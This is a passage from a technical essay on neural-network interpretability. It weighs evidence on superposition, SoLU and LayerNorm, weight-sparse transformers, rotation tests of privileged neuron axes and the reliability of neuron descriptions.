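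One of the researchers then checked a single neuron more carefully. It responded to the words "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this description. Among passages with weak activations, those that did not fit were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues warn that he knew which passages came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, which could have biased the result, although the effect seemed to them too striking not to be real.

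They regard this as exactly what one would expect if the LayerNorm were being used to "smuggle" distributed features past SoLU. The result would also fit a less interesting explanation. LayerNorm enlarges any vector whose activations are all small, whether they carry useful features or noise. On tokens unrelated to "left" or "right", the neuron's tiny activations would grow in either case, and a researcher would see more unrelated passages.

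The check shows that the neuron's weak activity has more than one cause, but not that the model uses that activity, because training doesn't necessarily remove noise from the activations. Even if LayerNorm made the noise large enough to harm predictions, training could adjust the next matrix to filter it out and leave the activations unchanged.

### Are the hidden features essential?

The main evidence that the model uses distributed features comes from performance. Models got worse with SoLU, which suppresses these features, and recovered with the addition of LayerNorm, which can restore them. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the first real evidence for the superposition hypothesis over its alternatives, but call it "circumstantial". They only "suspect" that many distributed features are essential to achieving a low loss.

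LayerNorm might also have helped by making training easier, as it was meant to, and there is independent evidence that it can. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) put a LayerNorm in the same position in GELU models, along with several other changes. GELU does not shrink spread patterns as SoLU does, so LayerNorm had no such loss to repair. Even so, removing this LayerNorm from a model with 125 million parameters raised its perplexity from 15.88 to 16.14. They attribute the benefit of their design to more equal gradient sizes across layers, where gradients are the signals that determine how much training changes each weight.

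By a rough calculation, this benefit is probably too small to explain the whole recovery. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the rise Shleifer and colleagues measured corresponds to about 0.016 nats. In the SoLU study, a 5% change in effective size corresponded to a change in loss of about 0.01 nats. At that rate, a model that performs like one 30–50% smaller has a loss about 0.07 to 0.14 nats higher. An improvement of 0.016 nats would make up between a tenth and a quarter of that difference.

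However, the two studies used different models and data, and SoLU may create training problems that GELU does not. For example, the size of SoLU's output varies greatly with how many neurons are active. LayerNorm removes that variation, so it could have helped training more in SoLU models than in GELU models.

Another explanation involves only neuron-aligned features, which SoLU also suppresses when several occur together. If two features each have their own neuron and both neurons have a value of 4, the hidden vector (4, 4, 0, 0) becomes about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), so each feature loses about half its strength. With 50 equally active neurons, each feature would keep at most a fiftieth of its strength. LayerNorm then turns (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same vector it produced from the faint pattern (1, 1, 0, 0).

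So a model whose features were perfectly aligned with neurons could also get worse with SoLU and recover with LayerNorm if many features were active at once. A researcher might then underestimate how strongly some neurons affected the output, but could still find every feature by studying neurons one at a time. The performance results alone are not enough to distinguish this case from one with distributed features.

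The direct test would be to remove the weak, spread activity from a SoLU model and measure the loss. Elhage and colleagues report no such test. Researchers have since removed weak activations from ordinary models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping the strongest 7.8% of certain neurons in one such model raised the loss by only 2.9%. These results do not carry over directly to SoLU models, because the LayerNorm in those models can make weak activations strong again.

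Elhage and colleagues warn that a researcher who looked only at the SoLU activations could easily get "a false sense that one understands all the features". This warning holds even if few features are hidden. The 60% score would add to this false sense, because the change that raised it may also have made the remaining features harder to find. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many features they had not understood before.

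### Later attempts to find the hidden features

In January 2023, one of the study's authors listed the LayerNorm explanation as an open problem for other researchers to test. Nanda (2023), in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, suggested three kinds of evidence to look for in a one-layer SoLU model:

- large differences between tokens in how much the LayerNorm scales the activations
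- neurons with a low activation before the LayerNorm but a large direct effect on the model's output
- tokens on which the MLP layer as a whole has a large effect on the output but no single neuron does

Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), a small team at a weekend-style research competition, tried all three in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. They found that the scaling varied with the input. It grew with the length of ordinary sentences, for example, but fell again for long strings of random words. They then took the weakest 10% of activations at each position, ablated the corresponding values after the LayerNorm and recorded the change in loss. Important faint activations would have stood out as a cluster with large effects, but no such cluster appeared, either among the weakest activations or when the team repeated the test with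 all activations.

They also looked for positions that mattered to the loss even though no neuron's activation was far above average. If the explanation were right, the LayerNorm should have enlarged the activations more at these positions than elsewhere, but they found no difference. They concluded that they had no compelling evidence for the explanation and that the question remained open.

This is weak evidence against hidden features. Bagiński and colleagues worked quickly on a small set of prompts and did not carefully check their code. They also seem to have tested activations one at a time, which would barely affect a feature spread over many neurons. A better test would remove all activity along the feature's direction.

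A different kind of experiment hints that SoLU models might have fewer features rather than hidden ones. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes joining parts of small SoLU and GELU models through a trained connecting layer. Based on how well the combined models performed, the researchers conjectured that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers. The models had only three or four layers, and the experiment did not identify any missing features.

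By 2023, Anthropic's researchers had stopped trying to prevent polysemantic neurons by changing the architecture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains that they had trained models with increasingly sparse activations, until only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain the result with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or does not. The text contains one of four features, A, B, C or D, with equal probability, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A but has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is lower,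 at ln 2, or about 0.69.

An activation function that eliminated every distributed feature could therefore still leave neurons with more than one meaning. This kind of mixing is less of an obstacle to studying neurons individually than the kind that LayerNorm may permit. When only one neuron is active, no features are hidden in the weak activity of the others, and enough examples would reveal everything the neuron responds to.

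Bricken and colleagues instead applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer model with ReLU neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary, and these features can lie along any direction. No published study seems to have used this or any other method to extract the suspected features from a SoLU model.

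## Other architectures: how design changes what neurons show

SoLU changed one component of a transformer and made more of its neurons readable. Perhaps particular designs cause unreadable neurons, and a better design would remove them. Image classifiers provide the most striking evidence for this view, and transformers with very few connections provide the most detailed. A simpler experiment tests what happens to a layer when its activation function no longer favours the neuron axes.

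### Moving the special axes

Ordinary activation functions act on each number separately, so they treat the neuron axes differently from other directions. For example, tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It turns the vector (1, 0) into (0.76, 0), which has length 0.76, but it turns the equally long vector (0.71, 0.71) into (0.61, 0.61), which has length 0.86. In *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026), George Bird studies functions that treat all directions alike. These functions are isotropic, meaning that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. An isotropic tanh squeezes the length of the whole vector and keeps its direction, so both results have length 0.76.

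If a layer's activation function is isotropic, its neuron axes are as arbitrary as the residual stream's, so its neurons would probably look like mixtures of features even without superposition.

For *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), Bird built an activation function with special axes that he could rotate away from the neurons. The networks' activations tended to line up with these axes wherever he put them. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), he compared autoencoders that differed only in their activation function. Activations gathered into discrete groups when the function had special axes and stayed continuous when it was isotropic. These results support the argument that activation functions pull features towards neurons, but they concern the geometry of the activations. A group of activations can lie along an axis without having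 a meaning that people recognise.

### A cleaner image classifier

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped persuade the field that networks mix unrelated concepts, but in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that this was a mistake. He returns to InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier used in much of the early research. Each neuron is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Its early neurons were fairly clear, but researchers thought they could understand only about 5% of those in the last layer, according to an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*.

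Cammarata blames architectural problems that made InceptionV1's late layers "overflow", and weak tools that made those layers look worse than they were. In a network with ordinary design improvements but the same model size and training data, he found 99–100% of last-layer neurons "easily interpretable". This network was a ConvNeXt, a more recent design, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026). ConvNeXt has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. InceptionV1 lacks them, so each of its layers has to pass on everything that later layers need.

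This comparison doesn't show which improvement mattered, because ConvNeXt also has a different activation function (GELU instead of ReLU) and a different normalisation step. Residual connections are probably not enough on their own, because researchers have found polysemantic neurons in ResNets, which are image networks built around these connections. According to 高, Cammarata also thinks that better-performing models are generally easier to interpret. But researchers who automatically scored the neurons of vision models found that models that classified images better tended to have less interpretable neurons.

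It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the design. When Cammarata gives the 99–100% figure, he doesn't define "interpretable" or say who judged the neurons. In the SoLU study, the judges did not know which model each neuron came from. Cammarata's tools had also changed, and he writes that they made InceptionV1 itself much more readable, so part of the rise from 5% to 99% did not come from the architecture. If judges rated neurons from both networks blind, with the same tools, the remaining gap would measure the effect of the design.

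### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative to superposition starts from neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as an example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. One of their main tools was feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until a neuron fires as strongly as possible. According to 高, the training images contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these artificial images even when the neuron was detecting something else.

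Cammarata's team made the artificial images match the activations of real ones more closely, and also looked at what suppressed neuron 4e:55. They concluded that the neuron detects a sharp V shape. Fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while round shapes suppress it.

He reinterprets a second case in the same way. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, introduced superposition with a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons. Cammarata's team now think these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Dogs dominated the visualisations because the training data had many more dogs than cars.

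He calls the general process recursive generalization. A neuron begins with one pattern, extends to similar ones, and then from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think them unrelated.

Superposition predicts that a network that runs out of neurons will combine unrelated features, whereas recursive generalization predicts that each neuron will cover a broader concept. Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. He reports that all ten neurons were readable. One of them responded to curves and rings in general, and replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at particular angles. Cammarata also trained his improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300. The smaller versions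 might have one neuron for cars where the larger ones had several for different kinds of car.

An early layer is a poor place to look for superposition, though, because the toy models of Elhage and colleagues overlapped features mainly when the features were rare, and curves appear in almost every photograph. Each of the 1,000 categories in the training data is much rarer than curves, so the last layer is a better place to look. But InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons there, enough for one per category. The smallest of Cammarata's networks are therefore the most informative, since they presumably have fewer neurons in that layer than there are categories.

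### Telling the two accounts apart

A connection among the things that activate a neuron is weak evidence against superposition, partly because people find such connections easily. To illustrate recursive generalization, 高 describes a neuron that responds first to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. With that many steps, one could connect almost anything. As a control, researchers could mix the images that most strongly activate two randomly chosen neurons and ask judges to find the connection. If the judges succeeded about as often as they do with images from a single neuron, the connections they found would be little evidence against superposition.

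Superposition can also bring related features together, as with the twelve months that the ReLU autoencoder arranged in a circle.

How later layers use the neurons is more revealing. If the car detector's signal were in superposition, some later layer would have to recover "car" from a pattern across several neurons, none of which is a car neuron. Removing the activity along that pattern should then impair the recognition of cars much more than that of dogs. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 uses the supposed combination of dog neurons this way, and that he knows of no other published circuit that would fit. This is his strongest evidence against the original example, although it concerns only one circuit.

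Researchers could also train the same network several times from different random starts. Superposition, as Cammarata describes it, allows many almost equally good ways of packing features together, so the features that share a neuron with "cat" should vary unpredictably between runs. Under recursive generalization, those features should resemble cats in some respect in every run.

If superposition doesn't explain a neuron, recursive generalization may not either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways for a neuron to seem mixed. Its features may be perpendicular but rotated away from the neuron axes, the network may represent them nonlinearly, or the neuron may be part of a compositional code. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be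 easier to understand* (2026). That seems too harsh for the image cases, which yield clear predictions, but it is fairer for the claim that the same process explains most mixed neurons in networks generally.

### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI researchers have tried a more drastic change of design in language models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also restricted activations, though less severely, letting only a quarter at each point be non-zero.

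Having so few connections discourages a model from spreading a concept over many neurons. Sparse weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis, which it largely lacks in ordinary transformers. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees would turn a row of weights such as (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), so a rotated model would need many more non-zero weights to compute the same thing.

To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do it when they fixed all other parts at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

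The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues also showed that removing only the circuits' parts made the full models much worse at the tasks.

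Another circuit closes nested lists. It measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average, which suggested that the full model would make mistakes on such lists, and it did fail to close long nested lists correctly. This weakness probably could not have been predicted from a description that fitted only the examples used to find the circuit.

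However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they expect such models will never match the most capable ones. Even in small models, some concepts remained "smeared" across several parts that also did other things, especially in more complex tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition across small groups of parts may be useful to a model.

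### Readable circuits that may be wrong

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated the work and found that sparse models usually did have smaller circuits, and that these looked interpretable. But the researcher also gave several reasons to doubt that the circuits reflect what the full models do.

The researcher first tested the search on a nonsense task, in which a model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned it. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 parts. In other circuits, a part had one role in the full model and a different one once the rest of the model was removed.

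Another task was to produce the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Every example used for the search had one male name and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by outputting the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits seem to have done this, since they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was correct in 81% of those cases.

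Such a search can hide a distributed feature because of the model's final normalising step. Suppose 50 parts of a model each add 0.1 to the evidence for the right answer, for a total of 5. A circuit that keeps only five of them supplies 0.5. But removing the other parts also shortens the whole vector, and the normalising step then enlarges what is left. If it enlarges the vector tenfold, the five parts supply as much evidence as all 50 did. When the researcher fixed the normalising step at its original scale, the circuits became much larger. LayerNorm could similarly restore faint activity to full strength in the SoLU models.

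These problems lie in the search for circuits, so sparse training may still make models easier to understand. The replication also mostly set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Even with averages, though, the replication's circuit for the pronoun task needed about 100 parts, far more than such a simple choice seems to require.

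### Gated neurons and experts

Most current language models use designs that nobody chose for interpretability. In theory, a SwiGLU neuron can represent two features more easily than a ReLU neuron can, because its gated activation can be strongly positive for one feature and strongly negative for the other. A study that judges positive and negative activations separately, as Cammarata does for language models, could count such a neuron as two clean results.

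Gating can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's output in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of John's Gospel. The neuron does this only through negative activations, and an automated description of what activates it did not mention John. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but it contributes the same word in both contexts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They did not compare gated neurons with ungated ones, so the result doesn't show whether gating helps keep that rate low.

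Many recent models also divide their MLP layers into "experts", smaller MLPs of which only a few process each token. Gao and colleagues suggest that such mixture-of-experts models may have less need for superposition, because they do not use every weight on every token. Cammarata found them "roughly similar" to ordinary models in how readable their neurons were. He compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides their use of experts, so he could easily have missed a small benefit.

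### What readable neurons leave open

A model's design clearly affects how readable its neurons are. An isotropic activation function could make them meaningless, while a modern image architecture may make nearly all of them readable without making the model larger. No one has shown a way to do this in language models with as few drawbacks. SoLU barely reduced performance, but it may have hidden some features. Sparse weights require too much compute for large models and still leave some concepts spread across neurons.

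Even a network in which every neuron is readable could represent things that no neuron shows, as Cammarata's smaller networks illustrate. If one neuron covers all cars, the network must use others to tell a van from a family car. For example, it might have a "car" neuron and a "tall object" neuron, and compute its score for "van" as ReLU(car + tall − 1.5).

| Object | Car neuron | Tall neuron | Van score |
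|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Van | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Fridge | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each neuron has a single clear meaning, and a correct description of either would not mention vans. To discover that the network recognises vans, a researcher would have to study how it combines the two. That is easy with two neurons, but a layer with thousands of readable neurons has far too many possible combinations to check one by one.

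Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1 itself. Its early layers contain neurons that detect curves at particular angles and are among the easiest to interpret in any network. Yet sparse autoencoders found more curve detectors there, which filled gaps between those that single neurons show. To test whether InceptionV1 relies on these extra detectors, researchers would have to remove them and see whether its classifications change.

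## Rotation tests: whether neuron axes differ from arbitrary axes

People can find a theme in the strongest activations of many neurons, but they might find one just as often in arbitrary directions. To test this, a researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs and applies the same random rotation to all of them, which preserves every distance between the activation vectors and loses no information. The researcher then compares how well single axes match some target before and after the rotation. The target could be a list of labelled concepts or the neurons of another network. If the original, or native, axes match it no better than the rotated ones, reading a single neuron reveals no more than reading a random direction would.

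If each of the 256 neurons in a layer carries one of 256 unrelated features, every feature correlates perfectly with its own neuron. After a random rotation, each axis mixes all 256 features, and the best axis for a given feature typically has a correlation of only about 0.2 with it. If the features had pointed in random directions from the start, the best match would have been about 0.2 both before and after the rotation.

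### Image networks

In an early comparison, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons, and those that most strongly activated random directions, in networks trained on handwritten digits and photographs. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. They concluded that meaning belongs to the space of activations as a whole and not to individual neurons.

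However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest activations. Handwritten digits fall into ten groups, so the images furthest along almost any direction may come mostly from one or two of them.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this visual judgement with a count. They used photographs in which people had labelled the regions showing particular objects, materials, colours and other concepts. They marked the regions where each of the 256 neurons in one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, had its highest 0.5% of activations. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between its regions and the concept's was more than 4% of their combined area. After a random rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations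 via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in two networks.

This is much better evidence than a visual impression, although a 4% overlap is a lenient standard and the count includes only concepts on the researchers' list. Comparing networks with each other avoids the need for such a list. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that networks with different designs and training goals developed similar axes. People's brains also shared axes with each other and with networks trained on the same sense (sight or hearing).

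Activation functions may explain why such axes are useful. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small image classifiers while pushing one layer of each either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. Those pushed towards the reference axes classified images more accurately, especially when the layer was deep. But the measure of alignment also depended on the overall geometry of the activations, so some of the classifiers pushed away may have done worse because their geometry was worse rather than because of their axes.

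### MLP neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) recorded MLP neuron activations on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starts. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others. They then repeated the search after mixing the other models' neurons with a random matrix that acts approximately as a rotation. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had a best correlation with real neurons that exceeded their best correlation with the mixtures by more than 0.5. In GPT-2 small, the share was about 4%.

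These "universal" neurons usually had clear meanings. One fired almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma. The universal neurons also fired rarely but sometimes very strongly, as expected of a neuron with a single rare feature. For the other neurons, the input to the activation function was usually roughly normally distributed, which is what a sum of many unrelated features would produce.

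The low percentages do not show that the other neurons are arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues note that the threshold of 0.5 has no principled basis. A neuron can also have a clear meaning without a close match in another model. If one model has a neuron for all vehicles and another has separate neurons for cars and lorries, all three have clear meanings, but the vehicle neuron may correlate only modestly with the other two.

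A follow-up study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), makes a much stronger claim for the universal neurons. It applied a similar test to five GPT-2 small models and then set groups of MLP neurons to zero. It reports that zeroing the universal neurons, about 5% of the total, changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. If this is correct, features spread over the other 95% of neurons can hardly matter to these models. It would also mean that GPT-2 small barely needs those neurons, which is hard to believe, so the result needs replication before it can support strong conclusions.

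### Why the residual stream has special axes

In a 2023 study of extreme values in the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis to measure how far the stream's axes depart from the arbitrary axes that theory predicts. If every feature had a random direction, the coordinates of a token's vector would look like draws from a normal distribution, with a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

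Elhage and colleagues then narrowed down the possible causes. The extreme values remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that does not depend on the axes. Limited numerical precision also seemed an unlikely cause, because models learned just as well with scrambled axes. When each layer had its own rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared even inside the layers, so they seem to build up when many layers share the same axes. The main remaining candidate was the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's update separately using running averages of that weight's gradients.

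In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with two optimisers. With Adam, the kurtosis ended more than 100 above the normal value of 3. With stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale each weight separately, it stayed at about 3 throughout, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

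Experiments that modify Adam support the same conclusion. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that weakening Adam's rescaling reduced the extreme values in models with 130 million parameters. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), a version of Adam that calculates its running averages in rotated axes effectively eliminated the extreme values.

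Adam seems to benefit from some of the axes it uses. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model trained significantly worse with Adam after all its parameters were rotated. That rotation mixed weights from across the model, whereas Elhage, Lasenby and Olah changed only the axes of the residual stream, through which layers exchange information. So Adam may need suitable axes for the weights without needing special axes in the residual stream.

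These findings may not apply to some newer models trained with Muon, a recent optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), Muon has become one of the new defaults, and DeepSeek-V4 was trained with it. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 used a variant. If a weight matrix is rotated, Muon's update rotates with it, so Muon favours no particular residual-stream axes. However, developers usually still use Adam to train the embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the residual stream, so the embeddings could preserve some preference for the stream's axes. MLP neuron axes would still differ from arbitrary axes under either optimiser because of the neurons' activation functions.

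### A test of 12 language models

A coordinate with extreme values need not match any recognisable feature. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether residual-stream axes carry meaning in 12 models from six families, ranging from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three are Mamba models, which are not transformers. The paper sometimes calls coordinates "neurons", but it studied the residual stream after each block, not the hidden activations of the MLP layers.

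To compare two models, de Varda and colleagues gave both the same 627 sentences and averaged each coordinate's activations over the tokens of each sentence. They used 60% of the sentences to match every coordinate in one model to the coordinate in the other with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. They then measured each matched pair's correlation on held-out sentences and averaged the results. They repeated the procedure with random rotations of one model's axes. They compared Pythia-160M with the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start, 12 pairs in all.

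They also matched the models' coordinates with voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, in areas that respond to language. The voxel data came from brain scans of people reading the same sentences, in two experiments with eight and six participants.

| Target | Native axes | Random rotation | Native axes better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 12 of 12 models |
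| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 12 of 12 models |

The advantage of the native axes is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in a coordinate, and one of 0.25 for about 6%, so most of the agreement between models did not depend on the axes. This could be because both models' activations vary mainly along a few shared directions, so that almost any axis picks up some of that variation. In the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, all coordinates varied together along one such direction.

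Extreme coordinates could also create an artificial difference between neuron axes and rotated axes, because a rotation would spread their large values over every axis and obscure the other coordinates. De Varda and colleagues excluded tokens with unusually large activations and put all coordinates on the same scale. This should largely prevent the problem if they rescaled before rotating, as their description suggests.

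The brain results are less secure than those for pairs of models. The main analysis used the most reliable voxels, but even these responded very inconsistently when a participant read the same sentence in different sessions. When de Varda and colleagues matched only positive correlations, as Khosla and colleagues had done, the result for the 243 sentences became marginal. They attribute this to the shared direction in the largest GPT-2 model.

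The targets in a third comparison were properties that people recognise, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The native axes did better on average for all five groups of properties, by 0.018 to 0.054. For each group, they did better in at least nine of the 12 models.

The advantage seems to develop mainly during training. In Pythia models of five sizes, it averaged 0.003 at the start, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. This is consistent with an effect of Adam, but de Varda and colleagues did not compare optimisers. They suggest that a residual-stream coordinate may also take on the meaning of MLP neurons if it receives most of its input from only a few of them. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) suggests that those neurons would be similar across models because hard tasks leave networks with few good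 solutions. De Varda and colleagues say that the theory applies to MLP neurons but not to the residual stream, because it covers single units with their own activation functions.

### The best rotation

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that matched each target best, and it beat the native axes on every target in all 12 models. When they included all voxels in the language areas, random rotations scored 0.037 and 0.036 in the two brain experiments, the native axes 0.044 and 0.047, and the best rotations 0.057 and 0.067. The native axes achieved about a third of the possible improvement over random axes. For other models and for linguistic properties, the native axes fell much further short of the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are not arbitrary but do not capture everything that single axes could.

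The gap for linguistic properties is weaker evidence of missing features than it may seem. The 16 tasks involved only 23 measured quantities, while each model has hundreds of axes, so the search could align a separate axis with nearly every quantity, much as a linear probe would. A high score therefore shows that a researcher could decode the property from a combination of coordinates, but not that the model uses that combination.

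De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes come much closer to the best rotation in image networks and the sensory areas of the brain than in language models. They suggest that language may require models to reuse the same coordinates for many purposes, from grammar to reasoning. The difference could also come from where researchers measured, because convolutional image networks usually apply an activation function to each unit, while the residual stream of a language model has none. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of language models would help separate these explanations.

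Even for MLP neurons, a rotation test could not show how much the loss depends on features that no single neuron represents. Two models could have the same activations in a layer, and so the same scores on the test, but use those activations differently in later layers. Removing faint patterns spread across many neurons would raise the loss only if later layers used them.

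## Reading tests: what descriptions of neurons capture and miss

Rotation tests can show that neuron axes are special, but not what any neuron means. To find that out, researchers read passages on which a neuron fires, describe what they have in common, and check whether the description predicts the neuron's activity on other text. The results conflict sharply, partly because people find patterns in almost any selection of similar passages, and partly because researchers disagree about how much of a neuron's activity a description should cover.

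### The BERT illusion

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave it about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For a given coordinate of the vector, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in each collection.

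For coordinate 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with dates. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or coat. A researcher who had used only one collection could have been confident in a wrong description of the coordinate.

Two annotators then judged each of 87 sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set had been chosen at random or came from the top of a ranking.

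| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values for a coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

When annotators found a pattern, it covered about seven of the ten sentences, for both coordinates and random directions. But coordinates averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

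Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to how BERT's vectors are arranged. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in the novels come from a different region than those from Quora. Similarly, people in Italy's northernmost towns mostly speak German and Chile's northernmost towns lie in a desert, but "north" doesn't mean "German-speaking" or "desert".

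These coordinates belong to BERT's final vector for a sentence, where no activation function singles out the axes, so the result is little evidence about MLP neurons. But it does show that a theme in a unit's top passages proves little by itself. The theme should also hold in other kinds of text and be easier to find than themes in random directions.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that the field as a whole neglects such comparisons. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance, so some seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce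 plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### Descriptions written by models

Describing neurons by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of them. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activations and wrote a short description. A model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

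By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, according to Cammarata, who started it. That is about 5,000 neurons.

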